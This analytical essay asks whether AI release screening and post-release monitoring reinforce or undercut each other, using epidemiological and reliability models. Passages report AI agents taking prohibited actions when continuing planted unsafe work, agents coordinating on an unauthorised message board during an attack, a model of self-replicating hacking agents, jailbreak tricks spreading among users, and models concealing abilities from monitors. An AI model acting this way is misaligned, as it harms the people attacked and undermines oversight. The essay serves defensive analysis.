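The term $ab$ is the harm that either measure would have prevented alone. Adding the separate cuts counts it twice.

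Pharmacologists call this rule Bliss independence. *Mathematical modeling of multi-drugs therapy* (Koizumi and Iwami, 2014) illustrates it with the same percentages. Two antiviral drugs that inhibit a virus by 50 and 60 percent should inhibit it by 80 percent together, because each blocks some of what the other misses.

The table applies the test to the release with a 2 percent chance of causing a loss of 1,000. Screening lowers the chance to 0.8 percent and containment lowers the loss to 500.

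| Measure of harm | Neither | Screening alone | Containment alone | Both | Separate reductions added | Joint reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | 20 | 8 | 10 | 4 | 22 | 16 |
| Expected shortfall, worst 1 percent | 1,000 | 800 | 500 | 400 | 700 | 600 |
| 99 percent quantile | 1,000 | 0 | 500 | 0 | 1,500 | 1,000 |

The joint reduction is smaller than the sum of the separate reductions in every row. For expected harm, it could not have exceeded that sum, because the separate reductions add up to 22 and expected harm was only 20 to begin with. The same limit applies to any two measures that are both very effective alone.

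Some researchers multiply the fractions that each treatment leaves unaffected to predict the combined effect, and call any better result synergy. For two drugs that each have a 25 percent effect, this benchmark is about 44 percent (1 − 0.75 × 0.75), while the sum is 50 percent. A combined effect of 47 percent would therefore count as synergy under this benchmark without being more than the sum, which is the stricter test.

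A combined effect smaller than the sum of the separate effects is no reason to drop a layer of protection. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares a single safety technique that fails 1 percent of the time with a stack of techniques that each fail 10 percent of the time. If the stack has ten techniques and they fail independently, all ten fail together once in 10 billion cases. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) objects that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth", and begins its own answer by multiplying failure rates in the same way.

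Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, use a product to decide where to spend money. They write the probability that a given risk causes human extinction as

$$p = c \cdot g \cdot e$$

where $c$ is the probability that the risk gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, $g$ is the probability that the catastrophe then becomes global despite people's response, and $e$ is the probability that a global catastrophe then kills everyone. Screening lowers $c$, while containment mostly lowers $g$.

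Halving any one of the three factors also halves $p$, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise comparing how many times a budget could halve each one, rather than how many percentage points it could remove. For example, a catastrophe caused by a large asteroid strike would almost certainly be global, so $g$ is close to 1 and very hard to halve. Money would do more good if spent on deflecting asteroids or securing food supplies. Where every layer has a decent chance of working, they recommend spending on all three, because the cheapest improvements to any one layer soon run out.

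The formula also shows that the two effects overlap. If $c$ is 0.2, $g$ is 0.5 and $e$ is 0.1, then $p$ is 0.01. Halving either $c$ or $g$ lowers $p$ by 0.005, but halving both lowers it by 0.0075, which is less than the 0.01 sum of the separate reductions. So the argument for several layers depends on diminishing returns within each layer and does not require superadditivity.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge leaving out interactions between layers, which can help or hurt. Travel restrictions in a pandemic, for example, might slow research on a treatment. The joint effect of screening and containment could exceed the sum of their separate effects if the two interact, or if the measure of harm changes abruptly once both are in place.

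### Separate routes to the same harm

Engineers have a version of the test for machine parts. Eryilmaz, Coolen and Coolen-Maturi (2017), in *Marginal and joint reliability importance based on survival signature*, describe how to calculate joint reliability importance, which for parts $i$ and $j$ is

$$P(\text{both work}) - P(\text{only } i \text{ works}) - P(\text{only } j \text{ works}) + P(\text{neither works})$$

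Each term is the probability that the machine runs in that situation. If a machine has two pumps and needs only one, the result is $1 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -1$, so the pumps are substitutes. If it needs both a pump and a valve, the result is $1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 1$, so they are complements.

Either screening or containment can prevent a disaster if both guard the same path to it, as with the two pumps, but both must work if they guard different paths, as with the pump and the valve.

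Suppose a disaster can happen by either of two routes, but never by both at once. Each route has a 2 percent chance of causing a loss of 1,000. Screening closes one route and containment closes the other.

| Measure of harm | Neither | Screening alone | Containment alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | 40 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Expected shortfall, worst 1 percent | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

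Measured by expected harm, the two effects add exactly, since each measure removes 20 and both remove 40. Measured by expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 1 percent of outcomes, either measure alone achieves nothing, because one open route is enough to fill that 1 percent with losses of 1,000. The shortfall falls only when both routes are closed. If the shortfall is instead calculated over the worst 5 percent of outcomes, the effects add exactly again, because even two open routes do not fill that larger share with losses. The shortfall is then 800 with neither measure, 400 with one and 0 with both.

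This effect requires strong measures. If screening cuts the risk from one route by 60 percent and containment cuts the risk from the other by half, the remaining chance of disaster is 1.8 percent, and the expected shortfall over the worst 1 percent is still 1,000. Cutting both risks by 80 percent lowers the chance to 0.8 percent and the expected shortfall to 800, though either cut alone would leave the shortfall at 1,000.

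When attackers can switch routes, closing both can also reduce expected harm by more than the sum of the reductions from closing each alone. Suppose one group has a 2 percent chance of attempting an attack and can use either route equally well. If only one route is closed, the group takes the other and expected harm stays at 20. Closing both lowers it to 0.

For AI, the two routes could be an open-weight model and a hosted one. Screening is the main way to close the first, while identity checks and monitoring protect the second. Both routes can support attacks. The espionage group that Anthropic discovered in 2025 used a hosted model, and the researchers in Toronto built their computer worm with open ones. Switching looks easy for some tasks, since DeepSeek's open model solved AISI's hacking tasks for about a fortieth of the price of Anthropic's closed one. But neither the espionage campaign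 nor the worm shows what attackers do when one route is closed. A third route, such as stolen weights, would also undo the effect. If it too had a 2 percent chance of causing the loss, expected shortfall would stay at 1,000 even after screening and containment had closed the other two.

### A threshold for spread

Two measures that each leave the reproduction number $R$ above 1 may together push it below 1, where every chain of spread dies out.

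Suppose people share a trick for getting past a hosted model's safeguards. Each user brings in 0.6 new users a day and keeps an account for five days, so $R$, the number of new users each one brings in, is 3. If a test before release led the developer to strengthen a safeguard so that the trick failed for 40 percent of those who learned it, $R$ would fall to 1.8. Closing accounts after two and a half days would, by itself, lower $R$ to 1.5. Either way the trick would keep spreading, but both measures together would lower $R$ to 0.9, and because that is below 1, the spread would die out.

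By the branching formula, the chance that a single introduction takes off is 94 percent with neither measure, 73 percent with the safeguard, 58 percent with faster closures and 0 with both. Separately, the measures reduce that chance by 21 and 36 percentage points, or 57 in total, but together they reduce it by 94. The difference arises because only both measures together bring $R$ below 1, the threshold below which an introduction can't take off. Their effects on $R$ itself are independent, since the combined cut of 70 percent is exactly what separate cuts of 40 and 50 percent should produce.

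The contrast is sharper with more introductions. If five people discover the trick independently, the chance that at least one chain takes off stays above 98 percent with either measure alone and is still 0 with both.

The result also depends on the starting value of $R$. The table shows chances and reductions in percentage points, again using cuts of 40 and 50 percent.

| Starting $R$ | Neither | 40 percent cut | 50 percent cut | Both | Separate reductions added | Joint reduction |
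|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 64 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 128 | 64 |
| 3 | 94 | 73 | 58 | 0 | 57 | 94 |
| 4 | 98 | 88 | 80 | 31 | 28 | 67 |
| 5 | 99 | 94 | 89 | 58 | 15 | 41 |

When $R$ starts at 1.6, either measure alone is enough to stop the spread, and the other adds nothing. When it starts at 4 or 5, even both together cannot stop the spread, although their combined effect is still greater than the sum of their separate effects. This fits a remark in *Improving Control of Tuberculosis in Low-Burden Countries* that synergy is most likely when measures act on different stages of transmission and each is only moderately effective.

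Two measures can be superadditive in reducing the chance of take-off without being superadditive in reducing the number of users. Starting from one user, the average number after five rounds of sharing is $R^5$, which is 243 with neither measure, 19 with the safeguard alone, 8 with faster closures alone and 0.6 with both. Either measure alone prevents more than 90 percent of the harm, so their effects overlap heavily. Adding the second measure therefore has little benefit for a host that counts misuse in the first few weeks, but a large benefit for one that wants to stop the trick from becoming common knowledge.

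Some harm remains even when $R$ is below 1. Counting the first user, the average chain has $1/(1-R)$ users, which is 10 when $R$ is 0.9 and 100 when $R$ is 0.99. In a model of smallpox control, *Vaccination and Clinical Severity* finds the same steep rise in cases just below the threshold.

Research on human diseases gives the threshold argument some support. *Inferring the effectiveness of government interventions against COVID-19* estimates that the measures it studied together cut $R$ by 77 percent, enough to lower the average starting value of 3.3 to about 0.8. *Mass campaigns combining antimalarial drugs and anti-infective vaccines as seasonal interventions* (Camponovo, Ockenhouse et al., 2019) simulated giving a whole population both a vaccine and preventive drugs against malaria. The combination sometimes raised the chance of stopping transmission by more than the sum of the two separate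 campaigns' effects, but transmission stopped in few of the settings tried.

In AI, the argument applies only to things that pass from one holder to another, and so not to publicly posted weights. It may apply to AI agents that read each other's output. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) gives a simple formula for a harmful message that spreads among agents:

$$R = k \cdot p$$

where $k$ is the number of agents that read each message and $p$ is the probability that a reader both follows the message and passes it on. A developer can lower $p$ before release by training the model to resist such messages, and an operator can lower $k$ afterwards by limiting which agents can communicate. Progress on one factor can be cancelled by the other. Making agents ten times as resistant achieves nothing if ten times as many read each message. On a forum where every agent reads every post, even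 the most resistant model considered in the paper passes the threshold once there are more than ten agents.

Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied both factors in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*. To study $p$, they built 20 scenarios in which an agent could take a prohibited action. The four systems they tested did so in 0 to 5 percent of scenarios on normal tasks, and in 40 to 95 percent when the researchers inserted unfinished unsafe work and told the agent to continue. The latter rate was 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when they simply asked for the harmful action. A screen that used only normal tasks would therefore have missed most of the danger.

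To study $k$, Wu and colleagues examined public software for testing agents. In one popular package, two supposedly separate test environments could exchange data over a shared default network, and switching off the receiver's network connection stopped the exchange. So some measures act on each factor. However, the experiments do not show a chain of transmission. The inserted work also looked like the agent's own history, which an agent may trust more than a message from a stranger.

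The attack on Hugging Face in 2026 suggests that agents can coordinate on a large scale. Wu and colleagues cite METR and Redwood Research's finding that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and about 700 took part in the attack. It is unclear whether the agents learned of the board from each other or found it independently.

Cooperation among agents can create another kind of threshold. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, model agents that break into computers and use them to run more agents. Their equation for the population $N$ is

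$$\tau \frac{dN}{dt} = N\left[\kappa\, p(N) - \mu\right]$$

Here $\tau$ is the length of one attempt, $p(N)$ is its chance of success, $\kappa$ is the number of new agents per existing agent after a success, and $\mu$ is the share of agents lost during each attempt, for example because defenders shut them down. The population grows when $p(N)$ exceeds $\mu/\kappa$. If agents work alone, the chance of success is the same for any population size $N$, so size doesn't affect whether the population grows. If they cooperate, larger groups succeed more often, so the population grows above a critical size and shrinks below it.

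In Crawley and Tanaka's model, each doubling of the population adds roughly the same amount to the chance of success, at least over a limited range. Suppose ten agents succeed 10 percent of the time, each doubling adds 5 points, $\kappa$ is 1, and defenders remove 20 percent of agents per attempt. The critical size, above which the population grows, is then 40. If the developer removes some of the model's hacking ability before release, so that ten agents succeed only 5 percent of the time, the critical size rises to 80. If defenders instead remove 30 percent of agents per attempt, it rises to 160. With both changes, it rises to 320. The changes therefore add 40 and 120 to the critical size when made separately, but 280 when made together. A group of 200 agents would grow under either measure alone and shrink under both.

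Crawley and Tanaka present this as a toy model, not a forecast. It assumes that there are always more computers to break into and that a large population is no easier to detect than a small one. If defenders noticed large populations sooner, $\mu$ would rise with $N$ and might prevent take-off.

### Limited capacity to respond

Containment often depends on people who can handle only so many cases at once. Screening reduces the number of cases, which can keep these people from being overwhelmed.

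*Inflow restrictions can prevent epidemics when contact tracing efforts are effective* (Malmberg and Britton, 2020) models this for a region trying to keep out a disease. Infected travellers arrive at random, averaging 80 a day. The region has 100 teams that trace and isolate a traveller's contacts, and each case occupies one team for two days on average, so the teams can handle at most 50 cases a day. A traveller who arrives when every team is busy goes untraced and has a 10 percent chance of starting an outbreak. For a traced traveller, the chance is 0.001 percent if tracing is effective and 0.1 percent if it is imperfect. Travel restrictions can lower arrivals to 40 or 20 a day.

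The share of travellers who arrive when all $n$ teams are busy follows from a formula that telephone engineers use to work out how often every line is engaged:

$$B = \frac{E^n / n!}{\sum_{k=0}^{n} E^k / k!}$$

where $E$ is the number of arrivals per day multiplied by the two days that each case takes. With 80 arrivals a day, the teams miss 38 percent of cases. With 40 they miss 0.4 percent, and with 20 practically none. The table gives the resulting average number of outbreaks per day.

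| Arrivals per day | No tracing | Imperfect tracing, 100 teams | Effective tracing, 100 teams | Imperfect tracing, unlimited teams | Effective tracing, unlimited teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 8 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 0.08 | 0.0008 |
| 40 | 4 | 0.056 | 0.016 | 0.04 | 0.0004 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.0002 | 0.02 | 0.0002 |

With unlimited teams, halving arrivals only halves the rate of outbreaks. If tracing is imperfect, this delays an outbreak but doesn't prevent it, and if tracing is effective, few outbreaks would happen anyway. But with 100 effective teams, halving arrivals from 80 to 40 cuts the rate of outbreaks by a factor of almost 200.

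Used alone, neither effective tracing nor fewer arrivals noticeably lowers a region's chance of having an outbreak within a month. An outbreak is practically certain with 20 arrivals a day and no tracing, and also with 80 arrivals a day and effective tracing. With effective tracing, the chance falls to somewhat under 40 percent at 40 arrivals a day and to about 0.6 percent at 20.

The result is different for the average number of outbreaks, where the two measures together do less than the sum of their separate effects. Halving arrivals alone prevents 4 outbreaks a day and effective tracing alone prevents 4.9, for a total of 8.9, but together they prevent almost all of the 8 that would otherwise occur. The tracing teams can stop about 50 cases a day however many arrive, so the effects add up while the teams are fully occupied and overlap once they have time to spare. Nova and colleagues explain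 that results on different scales can conflict because effects that add up when measured as rates multiply when measured as the chance of escaping harm.

Overload can produce superadditivity in the average too if it makes the response to every case less effective. Suppose the teams take cases strictly in order, and tracing is useless after a few days' delay. With 80 arrivals a day, the backlog grows by 30 a day, so after ten days a new case has to wait six days. Tracing alone soon prevents almost no outbreaks. Halving arrivals alone still prevents 4 outbreaks a day, but combining it with tracing prevents almost 8.

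Malmberg and Britton's model leaves out infections among residents, who would also need tracing, and assumes a fixed number of tracing teams. They expect their main conclusion to hold if those infections are included. The fixed number of teams matters more for AI companies, which can expand their capacity with software. OpenAI, for instance, already uses AI agents to look for misuse.

For this condition to hold in AI, responders must be near the limit of what they can handle, and their response must work when they have time for it. There are signs of strain, including a backlog of unrepaired software flaws found by AI models. Anthropic's 11.4 million account bans in half a year don't prove that investigators are overloaded. They come to about 63,000 a day, far more than people could investigate one by one, but most automatic bans may need no investigation.

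Containment is most likely to work for hosted models. Open weights are closer to the case of imperfect tracing, because responders can't recall a copy even when they have plenty of time. For open weights, fewer dangerous releases would therefore mostly delay the harm. In Malmberg and Britton's model, with 100 teams and imperfect tracing, lowering arrivals from 40 to 20 a day extends the average wait for an outbreak from 18 days to 50. Such a delay could still be valuable if defenders used it to repair software.

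### Information that makes the response faster

Responders can learn from pre-release tests what to look for. For example, if testers find that a certain kind of prompt gets past a model's safeguards, the developer's investigators can watch for such prompts from the day of release.

This makes containment itself more effective, so the two measures are no longer independent. Suppose screening prevents a share $a$ of the harm, and containment alone prevents a share $b$. With the test results, containment prevents a larger share $b'$ of whatever harm remains. The joint effect exceeds the sum when

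$$b' > \frac{b}{1-a}$$

If screening alone prevents 20 percent of the harm and containment alone prevents 30 percent, the two together exceed the sum of their effects only when containment prevents more than 37.5 percent of the harm left after screening. In the earlier example of a release with an expected harm of 20, screening alone would leave 16 and containment alone 14, so the separate reductions add up to 10. If the test results help containment prevent 50 percent of the remaining 16, the two together leave 8, a reduction of 12.

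The requirement becomes harder to meet as screening improves. In the earlier example, where screening alone prevents 60 percent of the harm and containment alone prevents 50 percent, containment would have to prevent 125 percent of the harm left after screening, which is impossible. Information from screening can most easily raise the joint effect above the sum when screening prevents little harm directly. In the extreme case, a developer runs a test, releases the model unchanged and passes the results to investigators. The test alone prevents nothing, so any improvement in the investigators' response takes the joint effect above the sum.

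Epidemic control is a parallel case. *Mechanics of pandemics* observes that the effects of different measures often overlap. For example, when schools close, many parents stay at home anyway, so an order to work from home adds little. But the paper lists testing and targeted isolation as a pair that can do better together, since testing doesn't cure anyone and isolation works best when people know who is infected.

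An earlier warning can greatly reduce misuse. In the example above of a trick whose users double each week, a pre-release test that cut the response time from six weeks to two would prevent 94 percent of the misuse that containment alone allowed.

Testing can also help operators decide how many agents to run at once. In Crawley and Tanaka's model, a test of ten agents could show the population shrinking and miss the danger from several hundred. They therefore propose testing gradually larger groups in a controlled environment, measuring how hacking ability grows with group size, and estimating the critical size. Operators could then keep the number of agents below that estimate. Developers would have to repeat the estimate for each new generation of models, because more capable agents may be dangerous in smaller groups.

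Whether this condition holds in practice depends on which dangers the information covers. Investigators most need help with the dangers that testers missed, but the test results contain no direct warning of those. When testers find a danger, the developer may withhold the model or fix the weakness, which leaves investigators less to look for.

The information is therefore most useful for models that developers release despite a known or suspected danger. Several companies did this in 2025 with models that might help novices build biological weapons. Investigators could use the test results to see which parts of that work a model helps with most, and so which requests deserve attention. If the developer shares the results, they are also useful to others, such as laboratories that sell synthetic DNA.

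The evidence that developers use such information is stronger than the evidence that it shortens their response. AISI's tests of ChatGPT Agent led OpenAI to patch seven attacks, which improved the safeguards but not the speed of detection. OpenAI has also used information in the other direction, turning failures from limited internal use into new tests. To measure the effect on response times, a developer could give one group of investigators a new model's test results, withhold them from another group, and compare how soon each group finds planted cases of misuse.

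## When the two together do less than expected

Screening and containment work best together when each catches dangers the other misses. They can do less than expected when the same weakness defeats both, when the dangers that pass screening are also hard to notice later, or when confidence in one makes people careless about the other. Screening can even weaken containment if it leads to withholding a model that defenders need.

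### Shared weaknesses

If screening and containment each fail 10 percent of the time, and their failures are independent, both fail together 1 percent of the time. Engineers call an event that defeats several protections at once a common-cause failure. Sakharov (2026), in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, gives a formula for its effect in a study of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the particle accelerator near Geneva:

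$$P(\text{both fail}) = q_{cc} + (1 - q_{cc})\,q_1 q_2$$

Here $q_{cc}$ is the probability of a common-cause failure, and $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the probabilities that each protection fails independently. If $q_{cc}$ is 2 percent and $q_1$ and $q_2$ are each 10 percent, both protections fail together about 3 percent of the time. A catastrophe that requires both to fail is then about three times as likely as without the shared weakness.

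Cutting each measure's independent failure rate from 10 percent to 1 percent would lower the joint failure rate to about 2 percent, as would halving the rate at which both fail because of a shared weakness.

Screening and containment could miss the same dangers if they rely on the same list of threats. For example, when a developer's pre-release testers and post-release investigators both look only for known kinds of biological weapon, neither may notice a danger outside that list. Engineers at the Large Hadron Collider met a similar problem in September 2008, when an electrical fault released several tonnes of helium into the tunnel at a rate well above that of the worst incident an earlier risk analysis had considered credible.

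The same developer usually runs both measures, and commercial pressure to release a model early may also make the developer slow to restrict paying customers later. A thief who copies the weights can use a model the developer decided to withhold, and can do so without being monitored. If the developer uses one AI model both to grade test results and to monitor customers' requests, a trick that gets past that model can defeat both measures.

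Methods of training AI to behave safely seem to share many of the same weaknesses. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai compared seven methods against seven conditions that might cause them to fail, such as a model that only pretends to share its developers' goals. Three methods that are cheap to use today were each vulnerable to five or six of the conditions, mostly the same ones. These ratings are the researchers' judgements, not experimental results. Dung and Mai left out safety tests and monitoring, but consider them promising additions because they work so differently from training.

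Dung and Mai recommend prioritizing methods that fail for different reasons, even if those methods fail more often. Under the formula, pairing a measure that fails 10 percent of the time with an independent one that fails 20 percent of the time gives a joint failure rate of 2 percent, compared with 3 percent for the two stronger measures that share a weakness.

### What happened when programmers worked separately

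The most direct evidence on shared weaknesses comes from software. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested a method in which several people separately write the same program and the majority answer is used. The method's supporters assumed that these programs would fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that used radar data to determine whether to launch an interceptor against a missile.

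In a million tests, 23 of the 27 programs were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But they failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some tests eight failed at once. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other, but when the researchers asked which parts had been hardest, their answers were surprisingly similar.

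Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with programs written by AI. They used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed an initial screen of 200 tests. At least two programs failed on 429 of the next million tests, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many programs contained the same geometrical mistake. Of the 158 pairs of faulty programs written by different AI systems, 87 failed on exactly the same tests.

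Voting still helped, reducing the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. However, one very bad program accounted for more than half of the single-program failures. Without it, the single-program average would have been about 173, so most of the improvement came from outvoting that program. At the 95th percentile, failures fell only from 429 to 419. Redundancy protected much better against unusual mistakes than against common ones.

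Using different AI models helps more than using the same one repeatedly. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested programs from twelve models on 224 problems. Groups of three achieved 43 percent of the reliability improvement possible if their failures were independent, and groups of five achieved 44 percent. When one model wrote every program in a group, the figure was below 30 percent. The advantage of mixing models may shrink. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, cites research by Goel and colleagues that found models' mistakes are becoming more alike as the models become more capable.

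Screening and containment should share fewer weaknesses than the programs in these experiments, which all did the same job, because they serve different purposes and often use different evidence. The experiments are most comparable to cases where a developer relies on similar AI models for both screening and containment.

### What gets past the screen

Screening and containment can both miss the same capability even when no single event defeats both, because some dangers are hard for anyone to notice. Suppose 80 of 100 dangerous capabilities are easy to notice and 20 are hard to notice, and each measure catches 90 percent of the first group but only 20 percent of the second. Either measure alone would catch 76 of the 100.

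Screening and containment together do much worse than those figures suggest. Screening lets through 8 conspicuous capabilities and 16 subtle ones. Containment catches about 10 of these 24, so its success rate falls from 76 to 43 percent. About 14 capabilities get past both measures, compared with about 6 if the two measures failed independently.

Ghanem uses a formula from research on software reliability to describe this effect in AI models that write and check programs. For screening and containment, let $u(x)$ be the chance that screening misses a danger $x$, and $v(x)$ the chance that containment does. The average chance that both miss it is

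$$E[u(X)v(X)] = E[u(X)]\,E[v(X)] + \mathrm{Cov}(u(X), v(X))$$

The first term on the right is the rate at which screening and containment would both fail if their failures were independent, here 5.8 percent. The covariance, which measures how much the two tend to fail on the same dangers, adds 7.8 percentage points.

The experiment by Ron and colleagues shows how a screen removes most faults that cause frequent failures and leaves those that rarely cause one. A program that fails one test in 100 has only a 13 percent chance of passing 200 random tests, compared with 92 percent for a program that fails 419 in a million. Knight and Leveson gave each program a different set of 200 tests, because a common set might have filtered out the same faults from every program. AI developers use tests that resemble one another, which carries the same risk.

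A model that conceals an ability during testing would be particularly bad, since it might also conceal misuse from a monitor. But screening can sometimes make containment easier. If a screen stops the most capable models and passes those just below its threshold, the remaining dangers are milder. Containment can also use evidence that doesn't depend on how subtle a capability looked in a test. A supplier can notice a suspicious order for chemicals even if the customer's conversation with an AI model seemed harmless. If containment caught 76 percent of both subtle and conspicuous dangers, only about 6 of the 100 would get past both measures.

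### Confidence that weakens effort

People may respond to one safeguard by putting less effort into another. Knight and Leveson report that supporters of using multiple programs argued that each program could then be less reliable, which would save money on checking. Someone suggested buying the programs by mail order from hobbyists. Ghanem cites a controlled study in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, but were more likely to believe it was secure.

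Neither example shows that AI developers behave this way, and the effect would have to be large to cancel the benefit of a second measure. If screening and containment fail independently, and each normally fails 10 percent of the time, carelessness would have to raise both failure rates to about 32 percent before the pair did no better than one well-run measure. A smaller rise, to 20 percent each, would still quadruple the chance that both fail, from 1 percent to 4 percent.

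Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, make a more radical argument, that safety measures could make an eventual catastrophe worse. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, the climber asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall, but it will let her climb higher first, so it would be kinder to refuse. Their argument about AI has four premises:

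1. A safety failure will certainly occur. They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. People should not do something if they expect it to make things worse.

It follows that people should not provide AI safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle and consider three ways to avoid the conclusion.

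Optimists reject the first premise because safety might improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that every safety measure depends on fallible people and devices, and that near-perfect safety takes far more precision than causing damage does. Even if AI strengthened attack and defence equally, a brief imbalance between them could be enough for disaster, and a later one would be worse.

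Mitigators reject the second premise, arguing that people can prepare to limit the damage. Cappelen and colleagues reply that mitigation faces the same limits, cannot reverse deaths, and might delay the first failure until AI is more powerful. They concede that some measures both prevent a failure and reduce its harm, just as handles fixed to a cliff make a fall less likely and give a falling climber something to grab.

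Holists object to judging a policy by the first failure alone. One version of the objection is that people learn from failures, and another is that AI's benefits outweigh its harms. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that learning could keep pace, and they consider the benefits too speculative to rely on. A third version uses the example of a terrorist who plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. If only the village can be saved, saving it makes the first successful attack larger but reduces total deaths from 432,000 to 430,000. Cappelen and colleagues accept that such cases are complicated, but reply that nobody can be that sure of what AI will do, and that safety measures might bring the final disaster forward by attracting investment.

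The argument can hold even if the first premise is somewhat doubtful. Suppose a failure now would cause a harm of 10, while safety measures would either prevent failure or delay it until it caused a harm of 100. The measures would then need more than a 90 percent chance of preventing failure to reduce expected harm. If containment limited the later harm to 30, they would need only about a 67 percent chance. If it limited the harm to 8, the measures would reduce expected harm even if the later failure were certain. The argument therefore applies much less strongly to prevention combined with containment than to prevention alone.

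The third premise is also doubtful when screening leads a developer to withhold a model, because that decision limits the risk the developer takes rather than enabling it to take more. The premise fits better if a good test result, or trust in containment, encourages the developer to build and release a more capable model.

### When restriction hinders defenders

Withholding a model keeps it from some attackers, but also from people who could use it to repair software or prepare for an attack. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan argue for relying mainly on resilience. They were responding to the journalist Derek Thompson, who argued in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) that AI's unpredictable dangers justify extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan had already called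 for "resilience as the overarching approach to catastrophic risks" in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

Kapoor and Narayanan point out that automated tools have found software flaws on a superhuman scale for years. Anyone could download these tools, but defenders benefited greatly because they had deeper access to the systems they tested. The US government once restricted the export of encryption software for fear of helping criminals. Stricter controls might have held back secure online shopping and banking, which later came to depend on encryption.

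They also consider restriction brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, but AI has no equivalent. Rivals can match the best models within months, and one discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat the policy. If governments had neglected resilience in the meantime, the damage would be greater than if they had never relied on restriction. Resilience, by contrast, helps no matter which model an attacker uses.

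Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that resilience requires many institutions to cooperate, which the US government has not been good at organising. They also expect schools, hospitals and power grids to face real risks during the transition.

Those risks are central to the case for restriction in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). A defender has to deal with every flaw, because an attacker needs only one that was overlooked. Software in essential infrastructure can go unrepaired for years or decades, because the system cannot stop running or the company that wrote the software has closed. If attackers damaged a power grid's transformers, repairs could take years.

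The imbalance between attackers and defenders may be worse in biology. A pathogen copies itself and can spread before anyone develops a treatment, and many viruses still have no cure. Giving everyone the same AI model doesn't make attackers and defenders equal if an attack takes weeks and a defence takes years. Hendrycks and colleagues would therefore widely share technologies that favour defenders and restrict those that could help attackers cause a catastrophe. They propose tracking advanced chips, protecting model weights from theft, and having AI companies detect and block malicious use.

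In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner accepts much of this account of the danger but thinks that indefinite restriction would fail, because any given level of AI capability keeps getting cheaper to reach. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium. Controls in that world would become more intrusive and less effective every year. Inspectors would begin by watching large enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with enough land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

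Toner instead recommends using the time before a capability spreads, which she calls an "adaptation buffer", to strengthen defences. She supports limited restrictions that lengthen this buffer, but warns that it may still be too short if AI advances very quickly, or if a new technique suddenly makes models already in circulation better at hacking.

The two camps disagree less than their labels suggest. Kapoor and Narayanan think that testing before release could give defenders time, and Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, is easier to defend. The camps disagree most about biology and old infrastructure, where defences improve slowly. In these areas, the few months before open models catch up are not enough to make up for starting on defences late.

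Withholding a model can backfire if it weakens defenders too much. Suppose an open release would lead to 100 attempted attacks, and defenders using the same model would stop 60 of them, leaving 40. Withholding the model cuts the number of attempts to 60. If defenders still stop 60 percent, 24 attacks succeed. If they stop only 40 percent without the model, 36 succeed, and withholding it has achieved little. If they stop less than a third, more attacks succeed than under open release. Giving selected defenders access could avoid much of this loss, although it would not reach every small organisation that needs help.

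### Keeping the measures independent

Developers can reduce shared weaknesses by having different people draw up the threat lists for screening and containment. Investigators should still receive the test results, which can speed up their response, but they also need time to search for dangers the testers never considered. Human reviewers should record their judgement before they see an AI monitor's verdict because, as Ghanem notes, someone who reads the verdict first is no longer an independent check.

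Using another company's model as the monitor may help, but two companies can train on much the same data. Adding a different kind of check is safer, such as a fixed limit on what an AI agent can do or a supplier's check on laboratory orders. To guard against offsetting behaviour, a developer can set a minimum standard that each measure must meet on its own.

Different detectors can still depend on the same final step. Sakharov gives the example of LHC monitors that detect different signs of trouble but may all rely on the same equipment to remove the beam. In AI, several monitors may depend on one small team to close accounts. Testers should therefore plant a case of misuse and follow it from detection until someone has cut off access. They should also time the whole process, because even a reliable response is useless if it comes after the harm is irreversible. When no response could be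 fast enough, as after open weights are released, protection has to be in place beforehand.

A protection can also fail without anyone noticing. The LHC removes its beam when a required safety signal is lost. A model's host could similarly suspend the model's riskiest features whenever monitoring stops working. Too many false alarms would interrupt legitimate use and might hide real faults, so the host would have to choose the triggers carefully.

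Developers can measure how independent screening and containment are by adapting a ratio that Ghanem proposes. They would divide the containment team's miss rate for dangers that got past screening by its miss rate for a representative set of dangers. A ratio of 1 indicates independence, and a higher ratio indicates that the two tend to miss the same dangers. In the example of conspicuous and subtle capabilities, the rates are 57 and 24 percent, so the ratio is about 2.4.

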